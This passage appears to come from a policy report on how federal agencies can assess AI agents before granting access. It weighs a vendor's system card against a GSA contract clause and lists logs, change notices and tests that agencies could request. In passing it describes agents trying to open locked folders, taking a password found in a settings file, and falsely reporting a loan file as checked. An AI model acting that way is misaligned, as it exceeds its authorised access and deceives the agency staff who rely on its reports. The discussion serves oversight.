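A card also describes the model before the agency has done anything with it. OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests without the safeguards that customers get, so for some purposes those results overstate the risk. But none of the tests used a federal agency's permissions, data or backlog targets, so the results could understate the risk from an agent with an administrator's login. The agency can use the card to decide what to test. For example, if the card shows that a model often tries to get past access errors, the agency could put a few locked folders in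 its own simulation and see whether the agent tries to open them.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

A contract could give an agency the right to more information than a vendor publishes. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration issued a clause on buying AI, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must, on request, supply documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI. The government also reserves the right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

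These provisions could help an agency that suspects a model of slanting its answers. They are much less relevant to whether an AI agent stays within its authorized scope, because a model could describe every political dispute fairly and still take a password it found in a settings file.

Another part of the clause, which is closer to the problem, requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. An agency might use this wording to press a vendor about false reports, such as an agent's claim to have checked a loan file it never opened. The vendor could answer that it had made reasonable efforts and that some false reports are unavoidable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that officials could interpret these terms broadly to push a political agenda on vendors, which might make companies wary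 of demands under the clause.

Before giving a vendor's agent any credentials, an agency could go beyond the clause and ask for logs of every action the agent takes, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the results of tests like those in OpenAI's card. Vendors may refuse some requests, particularly for access to a model's full reasoning. Apollo, which specializes in such tests, did not have that access for GPT-5.6 Sol.
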